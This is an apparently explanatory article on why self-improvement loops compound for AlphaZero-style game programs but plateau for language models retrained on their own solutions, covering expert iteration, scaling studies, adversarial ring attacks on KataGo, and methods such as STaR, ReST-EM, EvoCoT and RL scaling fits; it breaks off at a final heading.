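# Why self-improvement loops compound in board games but plateau on language reasoning

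## What is a self-improvement loop, and when does it compound?

In a self-improvement loop, an AI model produces outputs, some procedure selects or constructs better ones, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like these. The updated model then begins the next round. The best-known success of this method is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues started AlphaZero from random play with only the rules of the game. Within a day it had overtaken world-champion programs in chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and in Go it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version of DeepMind's earlier program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Researchers have since run similar loops on large language models, mostly on mathematics and programming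 problems, but the gains usually shrink after a few rounds.

The term is also used much more broadly. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) discuss future models that would manage their own development, from data gathering to training and evaluation. That would be AI doing AI research, which raises different questions. Here, the loop is one model retrained on its own output, under a procedure that people designed in advance.

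Even in that narrower sense, self-improvement can include a lot of outside help. Yang and colleagues require only that the process run without continuous human supervision, so a stronger teacher model may take part. A closed loop, such as AlphaZero's, receives no new human data, no new problems from outside and no help from a stronger model. The process in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) was not closed. The researchers trained search programs on board games, turned the programs' search records into written reasoning, and trained language models on the text. One small model's average score across six mathematics benchmarks rose substantially, from 24.1 to 36.6, but the better outputs came from the game programs, and the language model only learned from them.

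### The cycle that both cases share

Set side by side, AlphaZero and a language model practising mathematics go through the same steps.

| Step | AlphaZero | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A network with random weights | A model already trained on human text |
| Generate | A search picks the moves for both players | The model writes several solutions to each problem |
| Judge | The rules score the finished game | A filter keeps the solutions with the right answer |
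| Train | The network learns to predict the search's choices and the final result | Fine-tuning (further training) makes the kept solutions more probable |
| Repeat | The updated network guides the next search | The updated model writes the next solutions |

In both columns, training changes a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. On the first move of a chess game, a policy might give 40% to moving the king's pawn two squares, 35% to moving the queen's pawn two squares, and the rest to the other eighteen legal moves. A language model is also a policy. Its actions are tokens, the words and word fragments it writes one at a time. After "two plus two equals", it puts nearly all its probability on "four".

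The judging step needs a verifier, which is whatever decides whether an output is right or wrong. The rules of chess are a verifier because they determine whether a position is checkmate. A script that compares the last line of a solution with an answer key is also a verifier, but a much cruder one, because a solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning.

AlphaZero's version of the cycle is worth following in detail. Its network takes a board position and outputs two things, a set of move probabilities **p** and a number v, its estimate of how the game will end. Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which tries many continuations and concentrates on the ones that look best. The search favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet visited often. How often it visited each move then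 gives a second, better set of probabilities, **π**. When the game is over the rules supply the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second penalises the network for giving low probability to moves that the search ranked highly, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large. The network therefore learns from both the rules, which don't depend on it, and the search, which it guides. The search's output amounts to the network's first guess after a lot of checking.

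### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, gave this arrangement a general form and the name expert iteration. (They count AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero descends, as an independent invention of the same algorithm.) It has a slow, strong "expert", typically a tree search, and a fast "apprentice", typically a neural network. In each round:

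1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert works out a good move in each position.
3. A new apprentice learns to imitate those moves.
4. The new apprentice goes into the search as a guide, and that makes a new expert.

The fourth step separates this from ordinary imitation, where the teacher doesn't improve. Expert iteration also differs from older methods that improve a policy by looking one step ahead. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes it as improving the policy by planning over several steps.

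Anthony and colleagues tested the scheme on Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite edges. They first trained a network on about 400,000 moves chosen by a plain tree search. Without any lookahead, the network was roughly as strong as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. They then used the network to guide the search, and the guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games. Guidance made the search about half as fast, but the lost speed mattered little, since doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56%.

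Those figures contain the whole trick in miniature. Imitation brought the network up to the level of the expert, and putting the network inside the search then produced a much better expert for it to imitate. Over longer training, later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former tournament champion, when both ran the same number of search iterations, and its training curves had not flattened. (The board was small, 9×9, and Anthony and colleagues could not test their program against the stronger versions of MoHex that already existed.)

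### The language-model version

A language model cannot start from scratch the way AlphaZero did. Even two players moving at random eventually finish a game, and the rules determine the result. A language model with random weights produces gibberish, and *Planning in LLMs*, a forum post comparing the two kinds of system, points out that human raters could not usefully rank one such output above another. The loop therefore starts from a base model, the language model as it is before the first round. In Molfetta and colleagues' experiment, the base model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about four billion parameters.

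The expert in these loops is often just repeated attempts plus a filter. Molfetta and colleagues cite *Beyond Human Data* (2024) as an example, a method that sorts a model's own solutions using simple right-or-wrong feedback. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem of a certain kind on a single attempt. If it makes eight independent attempts at a problem, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. With a reliable answer key to pick out the correct attempts, the model can supply itself with correct solutions to about 83% of these problems.

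Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The model in the example has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@8 of 83%. The gap between them is roughly how much the model can improve by training on the answers that the filter keeps. But if the model has no chance of solving a problem, eight attempts are no better than one, because the filter has no correct answers to keep.

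A more recent form of the loop is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model by rewarding outputs that pass an automatic check. For example, a model writes eight versions of a program, a computer tests each one, and each version earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the versions that passed more likely. The steps are the same as those in the table, except that the model also learns from the failures and the rounds are usually much shorter.

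### Fixed and moving ceilings

Anthony and colleagues name two factors that determine how fast expert iteration learns. The gap between the apprentice and the improved expert sets an upper limit on what the next apprentice can reach, and the quality of the imitation determines how close it gets to that limit. A toy calculation shows how much the result depends on whether the limit moves.

Suppose a model starts at skill level 50 with a ceiling of 70, and each round closes half the headroom (the distance from the model's level to the ceiling). If the ceiling is fixed, the levels run 60, 65, 67.5, 68.75 and so on, never passing 70. If each round also raises the ceiling to 20 above the new level, every round adds 10, without end. In one intermediate case, the ceiling rises more slowly, so the headroom shrinks by a fifth each round.

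| After round | Ceiling fixed at 70 | Headroom shrinks by a fifth | Ceiling always 20 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 65 | 68 | 70 |
| 3 | 67.5 | 74.4 | 80 |
| 5 | 69.4 | 83.6 | 100 |
| 10 | 69.98 | 94.6 | 150 |

The last column shows compounding, where each round's gain makes a further gain possible, so progress continues over many rounds. Progress need not accelerate, and the gains in that column are all the same size. The first column shows a plateau, where further rounds of the same loop bring little or nothing. The middle column is also heading for a plateau, at 100, but the first few rounds don't reveal it. All three columns agree after round one, which is a reason to be cautious when an experiment reports one or even two successful rounds as evidence of lasting self-improvement. The scale can also mislead, because a test marked in percent stops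 at 100 however good the model gets. Elo, the rating used for relative strength in chess and Go, has no upper limit.

Yang and colleagues make continuity part of their definition, with each round depending on earlier results and amplifying them. This is a reasonable aim, but as a description it assumes the amplification that is in doubt, because a loop can run automatically for a hundred rounds and still follow the pattern in the first column.

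The sampling example shows how headroom can shrink even when the verifier makes no mistakes. At a pass@1 of 20%, eight attempts reach 83%, so filtering adds 63 points. Suppose training raises pass@1 on the same problems to 80%. Eight attempts will now almost always include a correct one, but filtering can add only 20 points. The model has improved by 60 points, while its expert has risen only from 83% to nearly 100%. In Hex, by contrast, the improved network made the expert much stronger, so the network could improve again in the next round.

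The same test applies to training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Planning in LLMs* likens the human rater to AlphaGo Zero's search, since each is a slow judge that trains a fast network, and suggests that the better network then improves the judge. This is clearly true of the search but seems doubtful for the human, because reading better answers does not improve a person's judgment at nearly the same rate.

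### What could move the ceiling?

AlphaZero shows that a model can learn from its own output. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* argues more broadly that training new language models on the text of older ones need not be self-defeating and is on a continuum with what AlphaZero does. A commenter under *Planning in LLMs* asked of any such bootstrap, "where does improvement come from?" The commenter answered that AlphaZero improves by using computation to explore a perfect model of the game, and that there is nothing to Go outside the game. A language model that retrains on its own longer deliberations gets no access to anything new and learns only a shortcut to the best answer it could already reach. Molfetta and colleagues have a related worry that when a learner helps to produce its own training data, the quality of the data stays tied to the learner's current errors.

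One forum commenter claimed that retraining a language model on its own output works for two or three iterations and then stops, so something present in AlphaZero must be missing. This is an informal impression, not a measurement. But the jump from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, two models trained to reason at length before answering, reminded some observers of AlphaGo's steadily climbing ratings. Outsiders don't know what new problems, data or other changes went into o3, so the comparison is weak evidence about a closed loop.

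There are five possible explanations for the difference, and more than one could be true. The first is the win signal, which is always correct in a game, whereas reasoning is often judged by another model or by a key that checks only the final answer. The second is the simulator. A game program can play out any move exactly and discover consequences that its network missed, and nothing comparable exists for an argument in English. The third is the opponent, which in self-play (training against oneself or a copy) is always as strong as the player, so the task gets harder as the player improves. The fourth is the supply of problems, because a fixed set eventually contains only problems that the model already solves and those it cannot begin to solve. The fifth is that the base model sets the limit, and the loop makes its existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones.

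Ordinary language tasks lack most of these parts at once, so it is hard to tell which absence causes the plateau. Researchers can study the parts separately in formal proof, where a computer program checks every step of a mathematical argument. They can supply an exact verdict, add or withhold new problems, and see whether the plateau remains.

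## How far did AlphaZero's loop really climb?

AlphaZero is the usual example of a self-improvement loop that compounds. It started from random moves and overtook champion-level programs in three games, but its published learning curves flatten. Researchers have since beaten Go programs of the same type with strategies so weak that human amateurs can defeat them.

### One round of training

Each round works because the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. In AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search, one simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down a tree of possible continuations. At every position on the way, the search takes the move a with the highest value of

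Q(a) + k · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a, and P(a) is the probability the network assigns to that move. N(a) counts earlier visits to the move, N counts visits to all moves from the position, and the constant k controls how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search includes the result in the average for each move that led there. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move of its training games.

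Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. After 100 visits, A has received 80 of them with an average value of 0.10, while B has received 4 with an average of 0.05. With k = 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17 and B scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. The next simulation therefore goes to B because it has had so few visits, despite its lower probability and average value. If B leads to strong positions, its average rises and it receives more visits. By the end, B might have 600 of the 800 visits. The search's probabilities **π** follow the visit counts, so B would get 75% where the network gave it 10%.

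The averaging also helps. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel out over a large tree, whereas the traditional search in chess programs can carry its largest error to the final choice because it assumes the best reply at every turn.

After the game, training reduces the loss given earlier, which compares the network's outputs with the search's probabilities and the final result z. In the example, if the network valued the position at 0.2 and the player to move lost, the squared value error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. Move B's share of the penalty for disagreeing with the search is −0.75 × ln 0.10, or about 1.73. Raising the network's probability for B to 50% would reduce this to 0.52. The result z is a crude label because every position in a lost game counts as a loss, even the good ones before the mistake, but these errors largely average out over millions of games.

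There is one obvious way for this to go wrong. The search can correct the network only about moves that it tries. If the network gave a good move almost no probability, the move might receive no visits, and training would then confirm the original error. AlphaZero therefore adds random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search. In AlphaGo Zero, whose settings AlphaZero mostly inherited, the formula is

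P(a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

where η comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a way of drawing random sets of probabilities. With the settings used for Go, it puts most of its weight on a small random selection of the legal moves. If a move has a network probability of 0.1% and the noise gives it 20%, it enters the search at about 5%. The search can still reject it after a few visits.

### The 2017 runs

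Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer world champion, after four hours and 300,000 steps. In shogi, it overtook Elmo, the 2017 champion, in under two hours, and in Go it overtook AlphaGo Lee after eight hours. These times are short mainly because of the hardware. The team used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games and another 64 to train the networks. The chess run alone used 44 million games.

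The trained programs then played 100-game matches with one minute per move. In shogi, AlphaZero beat Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws. In chess, it won 28 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. In Go, it won 60–40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The blog post *Truth from Zero* (2017) describes the chess result as less impressive than those in Go and shogi.

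The Elo system turns results like these into ratings. If one player's rating is d points above another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Only differences matter, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would change no prediction. AlphaZero's match results correspond to leads of roughly 400 points in shogi, 100 in chess and 70 in Go. The chess figure somewhat understates the difference in quality because strong chess players draw so often.

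AlphaGo Zero trained for longer. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes two runs. The first lasted three days and 4.9 million games, and produced a program that beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The second used a network with twice as many blocks of layers and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The team then rated the final program against its predecessors, and also rated its network playing alone, choosing the move it gave the highest probability.

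| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The network alone was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan and 2,130 Elo points below the same network with search. By the Elo formula, it would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, a rate far too low to measure directly. So the network had learned a great deal from search but still played much worse without it.

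AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It lost a 100-game match to AlphaGo Zero 89–11, so AlphaGo Zero didn't need a human starting point to get further. The result doesn't prove that human games held Master back, since Master also used hand-designed features that AlphaGo Zero lacked.

### Where the curves flatten

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) points out that the learning curves of AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero end in long tails with very little improvement. The programs may have been approaching perfect play, or their networks may have reached the limit of what they could represent. These explanations are hard to tell apart in chess or Go because nobody knows what perfect play looks like.

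In smaller games, models can be compared with perfect play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. A version of MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to that size, so Jones set perfect play at zero Elo and measured how far below it each model was. Every run followed an S-shaped curve, from random play through a steady climb to a plateau. On each board, the best models plateaued at perfect play, and the fastest to do so on the 9×9 board took a little under three hours on a single graphics card.

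During the climb, the best available rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. A player with twice its opponent's computation won roughly two games in three. Jones notes a similar result in a simple contest where each player draws as many random numbers as it has computation and the highest number wins. A player with twice the draws wins exactly two times in three. Perhaps a Hex program is in effect sampling from a pool of strategies that grows with its training, though Jones treats the similarity as a possible coincidence.

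Progress was also smooth. Jones had wondered whether performance would jump, as it might if a model suddenly gained a key insight into the game, but found no jumps. This smoothness makes the scaling laws useful for planning. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that researchers can use them to choose a training budget, or the best network size for it, before training starts.

Neumann and Gros found the same pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after every turn. They trained networks of many sizes, repeated each run six times, and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. Their exponents correspond to about 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computation. This is less than half the rate in Hex, and they couldn't identify why. Each tenfold increase in network size added about 350 points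 if the networks trained for long enough.

In Connect Four this trend continued until the agents were within ten points of a perfect solver. It stopped there because they had almost nothing left to learn. The smaller networks levelled off well short of perfect play even with ample training, while larger networks in the same loop went further, which suggests that network size was the limit.

Neumann and Gros suspect that AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero had the second problem. If the law from the small games carried over, the networks could have been up to a hundred times larger for the computation that DeepMind spent on them. They are careful about this extrapolation, since chess, shogi and Go are much bigger games and DeepMind used a different type of network. The gap between AlphaGo Zero's network and its search supports their suspicion, though. After 29 million games the search still supplied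 far better moves than the network could choose alone, so the learner had not run out of things to imitate. (The gap during training was probably smaller than 2,130 points, because the rating games allowed five seconds of search per move and the training games about 0.4.)

### Beating a strong program with weak play

Stronger evidence that Go programs of this type are far from perfect play comes from a weakness of Elo. Elo assumes that strength is transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C. This assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, and Jones points out that Elo ratings for such a game carry no information.

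Ratings also depend on who is playing. DeepMind calculated AlphaZero's ratings from games between successive versions of AlphaZero, plus one outside program for each board game. If all these players misjudge a rare position and none ever steers towards it, the mistake won't lose anyone a game, and ratings will rise as the players correct their other mistakes. Neumann and Gros warn about this kind of bias when all the players in a pool share a restricted set of strategies. They checked their Connect Four results against solver-based opponents at many levels of strength and got almost the same exponent, but nobody has a perfect solver for full-board Go.

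Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for a shared mistake in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, but it could not inspect the network's weights.

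The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

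The second adversary won every game against KataGo without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

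Yet this adversary loses to amateurs, so no set of Elo ratings can fit these results. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies a rating more than 600 points above KataGo's, but KataGo is far stronger than any amateur, and amateurs beat the adversary. The trick is also simple enough for people to learn. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He could win even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional unbeatable.

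KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games (0.08% at first) from positions that contained such rings. The original attack soon stopped working. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different version of the attack to win 47% of its games against the repaired program, even when the program searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was the developer's method after a further year of training. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, the type of network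 behind language models. They trained this program from scratch, and it beat Go professionals in two games out of three.

| Program under attack | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A different trick, involving a gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Ring, from the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
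| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The separately trained adversary was almost harmless against the program with nine rounds of defence once that program searched more deeply, and each defended version usually beat all the earlier adversaries. But training against one ring did not teach KataGo to handle rings in general, even though the variations are nearly the same to a human player and equally easy to answer.

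KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails for large rings. But a transformer-based program had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the self-play process, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots, though they don't rule out a fault in deep learning more generally. DeepMind's own program is probably vulnerable too. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a private replica of AlphaZero that won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it ran 800 simulations per move.

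The ratings are still good evidence of strength against ordinary opponents, but much weaker evidence about the worst case. AlphaGo Master went 60–0 against professionals, and a player who doesn't know about the rings has little hope against KataGo.

### What compounds, and for how long

At 25,000 games per round, AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run had about 200 rounds and its 40-day run about 1,200. The shorter run overtook AlphaGo Lee halfway through, after about 100 rounds. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network generated training games only if it had won more than 55% of a 400-game test against the current best network. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continuously, so its training had no separate rounds.

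Over those rounds the network and the search improved together. Jones found that in Hex, a program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search. The network had already learned some of what the search would otherwise have to work out again at every move, so the same amount of search could achieve more.

This compounding was slower than a fixed gain per round. If every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points, and each round uses about the same amount of computation, then going from round 10 to round 100 adds as much as going from round 100 to round 1,000. Each round adds less than the one before, but this pattern puts no upper limit on the total, provided the network also grows. Perfect play sets the limit in small Hex and Connect Four, while in Go the network's size probably limited progress before perfect play could.

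The ring attack exposes a limit that the rating curve doesn't show. The adversary that beat the strongest KataGo network of 2022 also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. The rest of the training made KataGo stronger but didn't remove the weakness.

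## What happens when a language model retrains on its own correct solutions?

When a language model retrains on its own correct solutions to a fixed set of problems, most of the improvement usually comes in the first round or two, whereas AlphaGo Zero trained for hundreds of rounds. People supply the answer key, so these loops avoid the extra difficulties of having a model judge its own work.

### The basic loop

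In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this loop on GPT-J, a public language model with six billion parameters. They put a few worked examples before each question so that GPT-J would write out its reasoning before the answer. GPT-J made one attempt at each question, and they fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the correct answer.

Each round of fine-tuning restarted from the original GPT-J. This reduces the risk of overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. The researchers discarded each improved model after using it to write the next round's training data.

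On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-J solved 3.1% of the test problems before the loop and 10.1% after 36 rounds. By then it was producing usable solutions to only a quarter of the 7,473 training problems. The other three-quarters added no training data because the filter discards failed attempts. Zelikman and colleagues explain that improvement ends when the model stops solving new problems in the training set. After that, each round's training data is much like the previous round's.

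The loop went much further on addition. GPT-J began with under 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and became good at sums of one length before it made progress on the next, so for a while the loop did compound. The training set was unusually helpful because it contained sums of every length from one digit to five, with each length only slightly harder than the one before.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tried a similar loop, called ReST-EM, on Google's larger PaLM 2 models. In each round they generated 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems from APPS, a set of coding exercises. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data.

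On MATH, the largest model, PaLM 2-L, scored 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third, a total gain of about six points. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds lowered the test score. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily throughout. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would also explain why the problem was worse on APPS, since its training set was about a third as large.

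The third-round gain on MATH may be due to chance. In a separate single-round experiment, training on 4,000 problems gave a slightly worse result than training on 2,000. The researchers attributed this to random variation between runs, but they lacked the resources to repeat the experiment and measure that variation.

PaLM 2-L stopped improving while it still had room to improve. After three rounds, it could not match in one attempt what the original model could do by majority vote. The original model scores 44.0% on MATH when it answers each question 64 times and the most common answer counts, while the trained model scores 41.9% on a single attempt. The smaller PaLM 2-S also had room to improve, since it learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from its own. Singh and colleagues think this is because the larger model had solved more of the training problems.

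### Help with the unsolved problems

One remedy for the unsolved problems is to show the model the answer. When GPT-J failed a question, Zelikman and colleagues marked the right answer and asked the model for reasoning that led to it. For example, GPT-J might see a question about where shoppers put grapes before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The researchers then removed the hint and trained GPT-J on the reasoning as if the model had produced it unaided.

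How much the hints helped depended on the task. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, they raised the final score from 68.8% to 72.5%, nearly matching the score of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. With hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round, and overall accuracy reached 89.5% after 16 rounds. On GSM8K, hints helped the model produce usable solutions to only another 0.5% of the training problems, and ten extra rounds with hints raised the test score from 10.1% to 10.7%.

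Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) developed the idea for newer models in *EvoCoT*. They selected GSM8K and MATH training problems that a model had failed in all eight attempts. They gave the model the answer to each problem, had it write a step-by-step solution, and kept the solution if the model could use it to reach that answer. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, first supplying the whole solution, then removing steps from the end until the model had only the question.

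They repeated the process for three rounds. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests:

| Model | Original | After ordinary RLVR | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 54.2 | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 10.6 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |

All three models peaked in the second round. Ordinary reinforcement learning had raised each model's score by 9 to 11 points before EvoCoT began, and EvoCoT added at most 3.1 more. R1-Qwen-1.5B had also learned from the outputs of a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, so its starting point did not come from a closed loop.

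Small differences in these averages don't mean much. More than half of R1-Qwen-1.5B's gain came from one test, AMC 2023, where a ten-point rise is four more correct answers out of 40. The model's average fell in the third round mostly because of another test, while its scores on GSM8K and MATH rose slightly, so it is safer to say that it stopped improving than that it got worse. Llama3.1-8B's decline is more convincing, because its score on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems fell from 80.5% to 73.3%.

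Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern that Singh and colleagues had found. Its accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 78.0% to 82.7%, but after two rounds its MATH test score had fallen from 79.7% to 76.5%.

Liu and colleagues also looked at the problems that stayed unsolved. About a tenth had wrong answers in the key, so a correct solution could never earn a reward. In other cases the model couldn't explain the right answer even when given it. One problem involves a juggler who starts with three objects and adds two more each week for five weeks. In one attempt, Qwen2.5-7B calculated 11 and wrote that the key's answer, 13, must be wrong. In another, it calculated 11 again but put 13 at the end. Neither attempt contains reasoning worth learning, and the loop can't use a problem on which the model can't do better.

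### Thousands of small updates

STaR and ReST-EM collect a large batch of solutions and train on it before collecting more. Online reinforcement learning updates the model after each much smaller batch and uses the updated model to generate the next, so the training data stays close to what the current model would produce. Singh and colleagues chose large batches partly because generating solutions continually with big models takes a lot of compute.

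The best-known online run is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). It started from a base model that had received no fine-tuning on worked solutions. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers and earned rewards for a correct result and for the required format. The training method, GRPO, compared each answer's reward r with those of the other answers to the same question:

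score = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every score is zero. Online training therefore learns nothing from problems that the model never solves, as in STaR, and it also stops learning from problems that the model always solves.

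DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during 10,400 training updates. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the final score to 86.7%. Among the earlier loops, only STaR gained as much, and it did so on addition, a far simpler task.

However, besides updating more frequently, the run used a far stronger base model and many more questions than they did. Each update used 32 questions, and the whole run made 1.6 passes through the set, which implies about 208,000 different questions. Most of them came up only once or twice. After 8,200 updates, the researchers doubled the maximum length of a solution, and this change from outside the loop made the score jump.

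### What a fitted limit means

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied online training under more controlled conditions. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on worked solutions, then trained it by reinforcement learning on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the set many times. They tested it on another 1,000 problems from the same source. The longest run had 7,400 updates and used 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour).

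The share of correct answers, R, followed an S-shaped curve as the amount of computation, C, increased:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score and A is the upper limit the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computation that produces half the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. For the longest run, the researchers estimated A at 0.645, or 64.5% correct, and B at 1.70.

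With that value of B, the model has made half its total gain at C_mid, 76% of it after twice as much computation, 91% after four times as much, and 98% after ten times as much. A further tenfold increase would add less than 2%. In Hex, by contrast, each tenfold increase kept adding about 500 Elo points until the programs reached perfect play. The language model's curve levels off far below a score of 100%, so the upper limit of the percentage scale can't explain the flattening.

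There is good evidence that the curve describes these runs well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. When they ran a shorter experiment three times, the estimated limits varied by no more than 0.015 in either direction.

But the estimate depends on the type of curve. When the researchers fitted a power law to the same part of the run, the estimated limit was 1.0, meaning every problem solved. Leaving out more of the early results lowered it to 0.74. They reject the power law because the actual scores levelled off near 0.65, and they are probably right. Still, the S-shaped formula assumes that a limit exists, so fitting it only estimates where that limit is. They also tested its predictions only up to two or three times the computation used for the fit, so they can't rule out a slow rise long after that.

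The problem is worse for short runs, because the middle of an S-shaped curve looks almost straight when computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived both shapes from one simplified mathematical model of training, each as an approximation over a limited range. When they used fitted curves to predict the results of later training, the accuracy depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

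Even a well-estimated limit applies only to one model, problem set and training method. In an earlier version of Khatri and colleagues' method, calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised the estimated limit from 0.52 to 0.61. The problems and answer key stayed the same, so part of the earlier plateau was an engineering fault. Larger batches and a longer maximum solution also raised the limit, and dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time helped too. A larger model did much better still, surpassing the smaller one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning. A published loop may therefore stop improving because of its settings rather than a basic limit of self-improvement.

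### Counting rounds

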